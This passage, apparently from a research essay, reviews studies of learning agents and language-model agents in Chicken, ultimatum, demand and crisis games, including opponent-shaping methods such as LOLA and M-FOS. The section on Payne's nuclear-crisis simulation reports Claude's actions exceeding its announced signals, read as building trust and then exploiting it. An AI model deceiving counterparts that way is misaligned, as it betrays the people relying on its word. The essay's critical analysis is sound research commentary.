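| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 | 86% |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0.03% |
| M-FOS, random start | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 | 0.04% |
| M-FOS, learned start | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5% |
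| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01% |

In this game's mixed equilibrium, the agents would crash once in 10,000 rounds. A pair of LOLA agents crashed in about 8,600 of every 10,000 rounds. Predictions based on the mixed equilibrium would therefore underestimate how often such agents crash by a factor of thousands.

The usual explanation is that each LOLA agent treats the other as a naive learner that will swerve. Lu and colleagues found that, after a single update against most random opponents, LOLA went straight with high probability. The crashes suggest it then kept going straight whether or not the other agent swerved.

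*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) connects this to an older idea in economics, the Stackelberg leader, who chooses a strategy assuming the other player will see it and respond as well as it can. The paper shows that LOLA and several related methods approximate what a leader would do. In the contract case, a leader would insist, expecting the other agent to accept 3. Two leaders would both insist and get nothing, so their plans together are not an equilibrium, even though each makes sense on its own.

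Choosing a training method is then also a game of Chicken between the companies. If both choose naive learners, each gets 0. If only one chooses LOLA, it gets 0.94 and the other gets −0.97, and if both choose it, each gets −85.96. These payoffs are close to those in the agents' own game. In the mixed equilibrium, each company chooses LOLA about 1.1% of the time. Shaping has moved the conflict from the agents to their developers, much as the choice between stubborn and flexible agents did in battle of the sexes.

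### Shaping a shaper

LOLA looks only one step ahead, whereas M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. At each step it observes the policies that both agents have just used and chooses its own next policy. Training rewards it for its total payoff over all 100 steps, so it can take a loss early on if this changes the opponent enough to bring larger gains later. Unlike LOLA, it needs no formula for how the opponent learns, because it trains by trial and error over many simulated runs against the same kind of opponent.

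M-FOS did slightly better than LOLA against naive learners, but it swerved against LOLA when it had to start from a random policy. LOLA's first update usually made LOLA go straight before M-FOS could respond, so swerving was M-FOS's best option.

When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. M-FOS could now influence LOLA's first update, before LOLA learned not to give way. A simpler method that learned only a starting policy also reduced its losses against LOLA, to −0.42. This resembles a commitment race, in which a one-step lead can decide who gives way. Winning this way was also riskier, since the agents crashed about once every 200 steps, more than ten times as often as when M-FOS gave way.

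Two M-FOS agents almost never crashed, but Lu and colleagues had first trained M-FOS against naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. They used this schedule because training the agents directly against each other tends to be unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on how the agents start. Rival companies would need to arrange a similar schedule between them. A drone maker is also unlikely to give the sensor maker thousands of practice runs against its agent.

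### Two papers, two results for LOLA

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) used the same payoffs in *COLA* and found that some LOLA agents swerved. They tested exact LOLA, which calculates the reward the agent would get after the opponent's predicted learning step, and Taylor LOLA, which estimates that reward with a linear approximation around the current policies. Taylor LOLA is the form in the original LOLA paper. It crashed in Chicken, but exact LOLA swerved when the look-ahead rate (the assumed size of the opponent's learning step) was high. Chicken was the only game in which they saw the two forms learn different behavior.

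The payoff of −100 makes the linear approximation very inaccurate. Suppose both agents go straight half the time and the step size is 1. A LOLA agent's expected payoff is then −25, and it predicts that the other agent will almost stop going straight. That change could raise its expected payoff to about 0.5 at most, but the linear approximation gives 131, even though no agent can get more than 1. Taylor LOLA therefore raises its log-odds of going straight by 144, compared with 0.25 for exact LOLA. After that step, the agent is so certain to go straight that further training can't change its behavior. In the contract case, where the payoffs are much smaller, the two forms of LOLA take almost the same step (0.27 and 0.26).

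Lu and colleagues print the formula for exact LOLA, but their agents crashed as Taylor LOLA did. The simplest explanation is that their experiments used Taylor LOLA, the approximate form. The arithmetic doesn't settle this, because exact LOLA, starting from even odds, also moves towards going straight, though much more slowly. Different step sizes or starting policies could have contributed to the difference. Approximation error may have caused many of the crashes, so they are poor evidence that shaping agents in general are reckless.

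Willi and colleagues mainly studied a different flaw, which is that two LOLA agents learning together each wrongly assume the other is naive. COLA (Consistent LOLA) trains neural networks to give each agent an update rule that correctly predicts the other's next step. COLA agents swerved in Chicken at high look-ahead rates, whereas agents using SOS, a modification of LOLA designed to keep agents at stable outcomes, crashed.

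Willi and colleagues prove that two agents don't always stop being arrogant once they model each other correctly. In another simple game, even consistent agents can move away from stable outcomes because each tries to shape the other. In Chicken, COLA's good result does not remove the incentive to be tough, because when both agents swerve, either could still gain by going straight.

### The same learners in an ultimatum game

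Willi and colleagues also trained these agents on a small ultimatum game. The proposer can divide 10 evenly or keep 8 and offer 2. The responder always accepts an even split, so it learns only how often to accept an offer of 2.

A naive responder gains by accepting the unfair offer more often, since 2 is better than nothing. But the proposer prefers the unfair offer to an even split only if the responder accepts it more than 62.5% of the time, because 62.5% of 8 is 5. A responder that takes account of the proposer's learning therefore has a reason to refuse often enough to make the even split better for the proposer.

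At low look-ahead rates, every method ended with the unfair split. At high rates, only COLA consistently reached the even split. LOLA and SOS did not, possibly because a LOLA proposer also tries to shape the responder and assumes that the responder will learn to accept an offer of 2.

Refusing a bad offer in this game can lead to a fair result, while insisting in Chicken can lead to 7 for one side and 3 for the other. Much of this difference comes from the available options, since the proposer can only ask for 8 or 5, so a stubborn responder can't get more than half. Results from Chicken alone could therefore make the effect of shaping agents on bargaining look worse than it is.

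### Stubborn rules and agents that recognise them

An agent can be programmed to be stubborn rather than learning to be. Littman and Stone's Bully strategy picks the action that will give it the highest payoff once the opponent has adapted, and then never changes. It is well suited to exploiting a Q-learner, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the contract case, Bully would always insist. A Q-learner would get 0 for insisting and 3 for yielding, so it would learn to yield.

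In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) tested a fixed rule that works in much the same way. The rule works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then chooses the action that does best against that reply. In one-off games of Chicken and battle of the sexes, it got the better outcome against agents that were still learning. When it played itself in Chicken, both players went straight every time and lost 10 each. When it played itself in battle of the sexes, both held out for their favourite outcome and got nothing.

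They mainly studied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They paired ordinary Q-learners with ones that counted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. (They call the loss-averse agents human, but no people took part.) In one-off battle of the sexes, the loss-averse learner usually accepted the worse outcome. In two of the three settings, it still tried for its preferred outcome about 10% of the time against other learners, but gained nothing because the opponent never switched.

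In one-off Chicken, the loss-averse learner did better than the ordinary one in two of the three settings, but Waldner and colleagues found no clear advantage for either. This is despite the larger possible loss in Chicken, which might be expected to make a loss-averse agent swerve more. When agents could remember the last two rounds, some pairs swerved about 80% of the time. If their choices had been independent, they would have crashed in 4% of rounds and lost 0.4 each on average. But learners' actual average payoffs were close to 0 in two of the settings, so some pairs may have been coordinating, perhaps by taking turns.

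An agent could avoid such crashes by recognising a stubborn opponent. The revised text of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) includes experiments with repeated Chicken. An agent that swerves alone gets −2 while the other gets 1, and both get −4 if neither swerves. Simple learners gave way to one opponent, LOQA, a newer shaping method that models the other player as a Q-learner.

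A more sophisticated agent did worse against LOQA because it modelled its opponent as a learner that would adapt to it and give way. LOQA also held out for a concession, so both went straight round after round. The same agent had beaten an older learning algorithm that did adapt, and its extra level of reasoning helped only when its assumption about the opponent was right.

The most successful agent against LOQA modelled several types of opponent it might be facing and updated its beliefs about them during play. It concluded that LOQA would not yield, so it swerved and received −2, the best payoff available. In the contract case, an agent like this would save the deal by accepting 3. But because it recognises stubborn opponents and yields to them, its rivals would have a reason to build stubborn agents.

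### Shaping a language model

Most of these agents have very simple policies, often a single probability. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated Chicken. Each agent gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if both go straight. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.

The naive learner saw the previous round and updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The shaping agent also received running counts of past outcomes, and updated its policy only after the learner had updated five times. It could therefore learn which early behaviour led to the best results later. During training, the shaping agent quickly became less likely to swerve, and the learner settled into swerving. After training, the shaping agent averaged a payoff of 2.98 per round and the learner 1.01.

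Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each, but in each of the ten runs the pair settled on one of the two unequal equilibria, where one model went straight and the other swerved. Unlike those in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, these learners had enough training to reach an equilibrium, and crashes in their game were much less severe.

An agent can win without being a shaping agent. In another test, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners extra information about past rounds. The better-informed learner won 80% of runs, apparently because of that information. They then changed the letters its opponent used for "swerve" and "go straight", which made it more likely to go straight at first. The better-informed learner now lost every time, 1.00 to 3.00. A shaping agent still won against opponents that initially went straight about three-quarters of the time, averaging 2.95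 to their 1.05.

One of the two naive learners was more likely to go straight from the start because of the letters in its prompt, so their final behaviour could be mistaken for one bullying the other. The results with shaping agents are better evidence of influence because the same side won from several different starting points. These results show that training can teach a small language model to exploit a learner, but the main experiments did not pair two shaping models with each other.

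### Threat, habit or commitment

Brinkmanship in Schelling's sense has three signs: one side raises a shared risk, the other can see the risk rising while it can still yield, and it yields because of that risk. The shaping agents clearly show the first sign, since a LOLA agent that goes straight more often makes a crash more likely for both.

The second sign depends on how the other agent learns. Lu and colleagues calculated each learner's expected payoff directly from the two current policies, so the learner in effect had the exact probability of a crash and could change its policy before the next step. The language model had no access to its opponent's policy and had to learn from rounds it had already played, including crashes. Neither kind of learner could detect the danger growing within a round and swerve at the last moment.

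On the third sign, a naive learner does respond to the size of the danger. When a crash is worth −100, it gives way if the other agent insists more than 1% of the time, but in the contract case, where failed talks are worth 0, it gives way only if the other agent insists more than 40% of the time. The danger causes the learner to yield, since without the penalty for crashing it would have no reason to swerve.

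But the learner doesn't need to recognise a threat. If a researcher replaced the shaping agent with a recording that reproduced the same policy at every step, a naive learner would change in exactly the same way, because its rule treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. The agent in the experiments by Gallego and colleagues comes closer to yielding to an opponent rather than to its surroundings, since it gives way after concluding that this particular opponent won't. Even so, it is responding to a fixed habit, and its decision doesn't depend on whether the opponent chose that habit to extract a concession.

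LOLA, the shaping agent, also treats risk differently from Schelling's brinkman. Someone who rocks a boat to make the other person row can stop if that person refuses. After its first few updates, LOLA often kept going straight even when the other agent did the same, more like a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel.

This still isn't quite a commitment, because a LOLA agent can swerve at any time and the company that owns it can retrain it. But once training has made the agent almost certain to go straight, its learning rule may be unable to reverse this within the experiment. This affects the other agent in the same way as if the first could no longer swerve.

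A learning rule could be a commitment, like the instructions that Schelling's bargainers give their agents, if it were hard to change and the other side could see it. These experiments mostly don't test what happens when the rule is secret, because they give agents direct access to each other's policies or many rounds to learn them.

### What a crash costs an agent

Lu and colleagues count each crash during training as a loss in the agents' scores, but a crash does not take away an agent's later opportunities the way a war or a bankruptcy would. An agent that loses 100 at one step has the same chance to gain 1 at the next, and two LOLA agents can crash dozens of times in a run.

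A company that trains its agent in a simulator loses nothing when practice negotiations fail. The sensor maker's agent can fail in thousands of negotiations against simulated naive learners while it learns that insisting eventually brings 7. If the company then stops the training and deploys the policy, and the drone maker does the same, two agents that have each learned to insist on 7 will meet, and neither will still be learning. Levi and colleagues regard avoiding disaster in self-play as essential for any learning method used outside a simulator, since an opponent could cause a disaster just by choosing the same method.

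If the agents keep learning after deployment, the early failures they learn from can be real failed negotiations. The stubborn agent in the contract case has only a 24% chance of getting through its first four negotiations without a collapse when it faces the naive learner that starts by insisting half the time. This may be acceptable if the companies can always try again, but if the first collapse ends their relationship, they will usually not reach the later payoffs of 5.6 and 6.1.

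Researchers could test for brinkmanship more directly by ending a run at the first crash, so that both agents lose all their later rewards. The learner would need some warning before a crash, such as a visible crash probability that rose over several moves. A shaping agent would then have a reason to raise the risk slowly, watch whether the learner gave way, and stop if it didn't. If the shaping agent still drove straight from the beginning, that would be better evidence that it had learned the habit from crashes it could survive.

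## How language-model agents bargain and threaten

Most agents that researchers train on Chicken learn the game only from the rewards they receive. A language model's training text includes game-theory textbooks, Schelling's arguments and histories of the Cuban missile crisis, so it may recognise the game before it plays a round. It can also make promises and threats in words.

The experiments in this section also prompt the models instead of training them. The researcher describes the rules in text and the model answers, with its weights unchanged from round to round. A payoff of 7 is therefore a number in the instructions, which the model need not maximise, rather than a reward that changes its behaviour as it would a naive learner's. The model may instead imitate a fair colleague or a wartime leader, so the wording of the task can affect its choices as much as the payoffs do.

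### Swerving in Chicken

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The games included Chicken, a version of Chicken with a worse crash, the Nash demand game and a game of alternating offers. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other and copies of themselves, five times per pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, once each. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

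In Chicken, 20 of the 25 models went straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. This figure pools the two versions, so it doesn't show whether a worse crash made the models more cautious. In the contract version, two agents this cautious would nearly always split the 10 evenly.

They might do worse if they could name their own shares. In the Nash demand game, with 100 tokens to divide, Anthropic's six models asked for between 32 and 41 on average, while OpenAI's newest models asked for more. If the two companies' agents each asked for 3.7 of the 10, they would always reach a deal but leave 2.6 unclaimed. An opponent that knew their habits could ask for 6 and get it. (Asking for little isn't always timid, though. It is the best reply to an opponent that always asks for a lot, and the frontier models faced only fixed opponents.)

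Some models swerve much less often. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) had ten models with downloadable weights play one-round games of Chicken, 300 for each pairing. Granite 4.1 8B went straight 96% of the time, while the smaller 3B and larger 30B versions never did.

Swerving was a better choice than going straight in this group. Granite 4.1 3B, which always swerved, had the highest score (87.5 out of 100), and the 8B version had the lowest (69.6). In the contract table, insisting is better than yielding only if the other agent insists less than 40% of the time. The threshold in this game may differ, but opponents went straight often enough to exceed it.

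Mammadli and colleagues also estimated how many runs a fair comparison between models needs. The share of differences they could detect levelled off only at around 150 runs per pairing. Each of the frontier models Affonso tested played each fixed opponent only once per game, so by that standard small differences between them mean little.

A company also cannot assume that the next version of a model will behave like the last. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose over several generations of Google's models, from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

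### Does Chicken predict what a model will demand?

If Chicken were a good model of distributional conflict, a language model that refuses to yield in Chicken should also demand more when it can demand any share. Affonso had the data to test this but did not. The paper instead compares demands with how often the language models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and finds no connection. Average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total.

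Even that result is weaker than it appears, because the range comes from games between models, while the four models that cooperated about 70% of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) played only against fixed strategies.

A comparison with Chicken would have had a different problem, because most of the models almost always swerved even though their demands differed a good deal. Two agents that each ask for 3.2 of the 10 always reach a deal, while two that each ask for 5.1 never do. If both pairs swerved in Chicken, their play there would not predict this difference.

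Mammadli and colleagues come closest to a test. They also had models play a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. As in Chicken, each firm would like the other to hold back, but it can choose any quantity instead of just two options.

They reduced seven measures of behaviour, taken from four of their five games, to the few dimensions that best separated the models. The most important dimension explained 43% of the differences. Models that ranked high on it tended both to go straight in Chicken and to produce more than their rivals in the duopoly. This suggests that behaviour in Chicken partly reflects general competitiveness. But there were only ten models, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. Producing more than a rival is also not quite the same as demanding a larger share.

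### What talking changes

Talking should help most in battle of the sexes, where the agents only have to match their choices. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Two agents running on the same model played either one round or ten. In each round, one agent received 10 and the other 7 if their choices matched, and both received nothing otherwise. Each agent had instructions to be cooperative or selfish, and in half of the conditions the agents exchanged messages before every choice.

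Messages often failed to help. Without them, GPT-4o's agents almost never matched at first, but matched moderately often by the end of ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and ended up matching less often. Llama 4 Maverick did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. Buscemi and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the differences between languages may be due to chance.

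GPT-4o agents almost never match at the start, which is much worse than they would do by choosing at random. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each agent insists 10/17 of the time, or about 59%, and the two match in 48% of rounds. The likely reason for GPT-4o's poor start, as in the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, is that copies of one model tend to insist together or yield together. A message doesn't solve this if both copies announce the same plan.

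Messages appeared to help more in Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, two agents each chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the other attacked. The agents didn't know how long the game could last. Each model played 20 games against a copy of itself without messages and 20 with them.

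| Model | Games ending in war, no messages | Games ending in war, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% |

Wars were less common in games where agents could exchange messages, but almost all of the reduction came before any agent had read one. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first period, as did 51 of the 52 wars in games without. This makes it doubtful that messages reduced war by letting agents build trust and agree on informal rules, as Chupilkin concludes. Perhaps agents that expected to be able to talk were willing to wait one period, or perhaps the extra instructions made peace look like the expected choice. Reading messages could have prevented few later wars, because peace that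 survived the first period nearly always lasted even without messages (in 28 of 29 games).

In public messages, one GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a period ahead, which resembles the waiting period that could make a commitment race safer. Other GPT-5 agents announced that they were attacking. These announcements weren't threats in Schelling's sense, because the attack ended the game at once and left the other side no chance to yield.

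This game is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, not Chicken, so a cautious player has reason to attack. GPT-5 explained one first-period attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In Chicken, the worst payoff comes when neither player yields, so the same caution would lead a model to yield. A model could therefore look aggressive in Chupilkin's game and timid in Affonso's while reasoning the same way in both.

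### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a crisis in which the danger could grow from turn to turn, as it cannot in a single round of Chicken. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 steps, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each step a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

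Each model began a turn by assessing the situation and forecasting its rival's next move. It then announced what it would do, which was its signal, and separately chose what it actually did. Each model could see its rival's signals and actions from recent turns, so it could check whether the rival kept its word. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. The Chicken table does not represent reputation, accidents or gradual escalation.

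| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| Turns that treat unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

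Claude's honesty seemed to depend on the stakes. At the lowest levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time in the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, and 60% of the time at the highest levels. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and then exploiting it.

Some of the pattern probably comes from how Payne measured it. An action counted as matching the signal if it fell within 50 points of it, and all the conventional steps lie between 0 and 100. A leader would therefore count as keeping its word if it announced limited sanctions (20) and then ordered artillery fire (60), but not if it announced a tactical nuclear strike (450) and went one step further (575).

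Payne also seems to sort the turns by the action Claude took. If so, even an agent that strayed from its signals at random would exceed them most often on its most aggressive turns. Claude still seems to have had some real tendency to exceed its signals, because across all turns it did so 17.8% of the time and fell short 10.5% of the time.

The signals were a weak way to commit. Each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, after both had acted. None of the 30 steps let a side make it impossible for itself to back down, as a driver in Chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel. Claude reasoned about commitment in 85% of its games, but it was mostly thinking about its reputation.

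The crisis comes closer to brinkmanship, since each side could raise the danger and watch the other's response. But across 268 nuclear-level actions, the rival de-escalated on the following turn only 25% of the time. To tell whether the threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often rivals de-escalated after milder actions. A side could also win without its rival yielding, because the rules moved territory towards whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game.

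No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. This looks like the opposite of what Affonso found in Chicken, where most models rarely insisted. The briefings may explain much of the contrast, because some of them gave a model that follows its instructions little reason to concede. In one scenario, the models read that "backing down or appearing weak" would make allies reconsider their commitments, and in another, that success required decisive nuclear action.

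The briefings also gave the leaders personalities, and described one of the two as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. In a game between two copies of Claude, the copy in that role wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before it had done anything to earn one. The prompts also asked every model to judge its rival's credibility on every turn, which must have made the models reason more about credibility.

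Payne replies that each model played both leaders, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same briefings. This is good evidence that the briefings did not fully determine the models' behavior. It doesn't show how the models would have behaved without the briefings, which could have made all three more aggressive while leaving them different from each other.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its typical peak was 175, the step for moving nuclear weapons forward, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of which also threatened the loser with destruction, so the deadline alone may not explain the difference. In Chupilkin's game, where only the deadline changed, telling the agents that there were exactly ten periods raised the war rate from 65% to 100%. A company that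 tests its agent in open-ended talks could therefore misjudge how it will behave on the last day before a contract expires.

### Are the models reciting?

These experiments may test what the models learned about the games in training. Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma are among the most written-about games, so a model that recognises one can repeat the standard answer. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that this knowledge explains why language models tend to cooperate in familiar games, and they assigned personalities to their agents partly for this reason.

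Chupilkin's ten-period games are the clearest sign that language models follow backward induction more strictly than people usually do. Under this textbook argument, both players should attack in the last period, so they have no reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first. Gemini explicitly used this method, step by step, and all four models went to war in every one of these games. By contrast, Affonso cites experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which 10% to 20% of people still cooperated in the final round.

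Replacing familiar words with neutral letters still leaves the familiar numbers. Affonso's main Prisoner's Dilemma uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both Affonso and Buscemi and colleagues use payoffs of 10 and 7 in battle of the sexes. Mammadli and colleagues argue that games are harder to memorise than ordinary tests because play keeps producing new situations. This argument applies better to a 40-turn crisis than to one round of Chicken, which has only four possible outcomes.

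In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time under the same rules. This gap is evidence against the view that every model is repeating the same lesson from the literature. The two models could still be repeating different lessons, because the literature includes both the argument that defecting is rational in a single round and the finding that reciprocity wins tournaments.

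Even if the models are reciting what they learned in training, the behaviour would still be real, since the agents that companies deploy were trained on the same texts. But a contract negotiation doesn't look like Chicken, so a model that swerves because it recognises the game may act differently when it reads a draft agreement with a sensor maker. Affonso planned to run the games with cover stories but did not do so at scale.

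A better test would disguise the game and then change its payoffs. A researcher could describe the sensor and drone contract without mentioning Chicken, and then lower the payoff for yielding to an insistent opponent from 3 to −1, which turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that works from the payoffs should switch to insisting, while one that has recognized the story as Chicken would probably keep yielding. The test should also vary the wording slightly, because Garcia Segura and colleagues changed a small model's opening play just by changing the letters for its two options.

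The same method could test how models deal with private information. In all the Chicken, battle of the sexes and demand games above, each model knew what the other stood to gain. A prompt could instead give the sensor maker's agent the odds from the earlier example, a 90% chance that the drone maker would accept 3 and a 10% chance that it needs 4. With those odds, the agent's best demand is 7. If the chance that the drone maker would accept 3 drops to 50%, an agent asking for 7 would get 3.5 on average, so it should ask for 6, which the drone maker would accept in either case. The agent should switch from 7 to 6 when that chance falls below six in seven, or about 86%. An agent that had learned to always propose an even split would ask for 5 whatever the odds.
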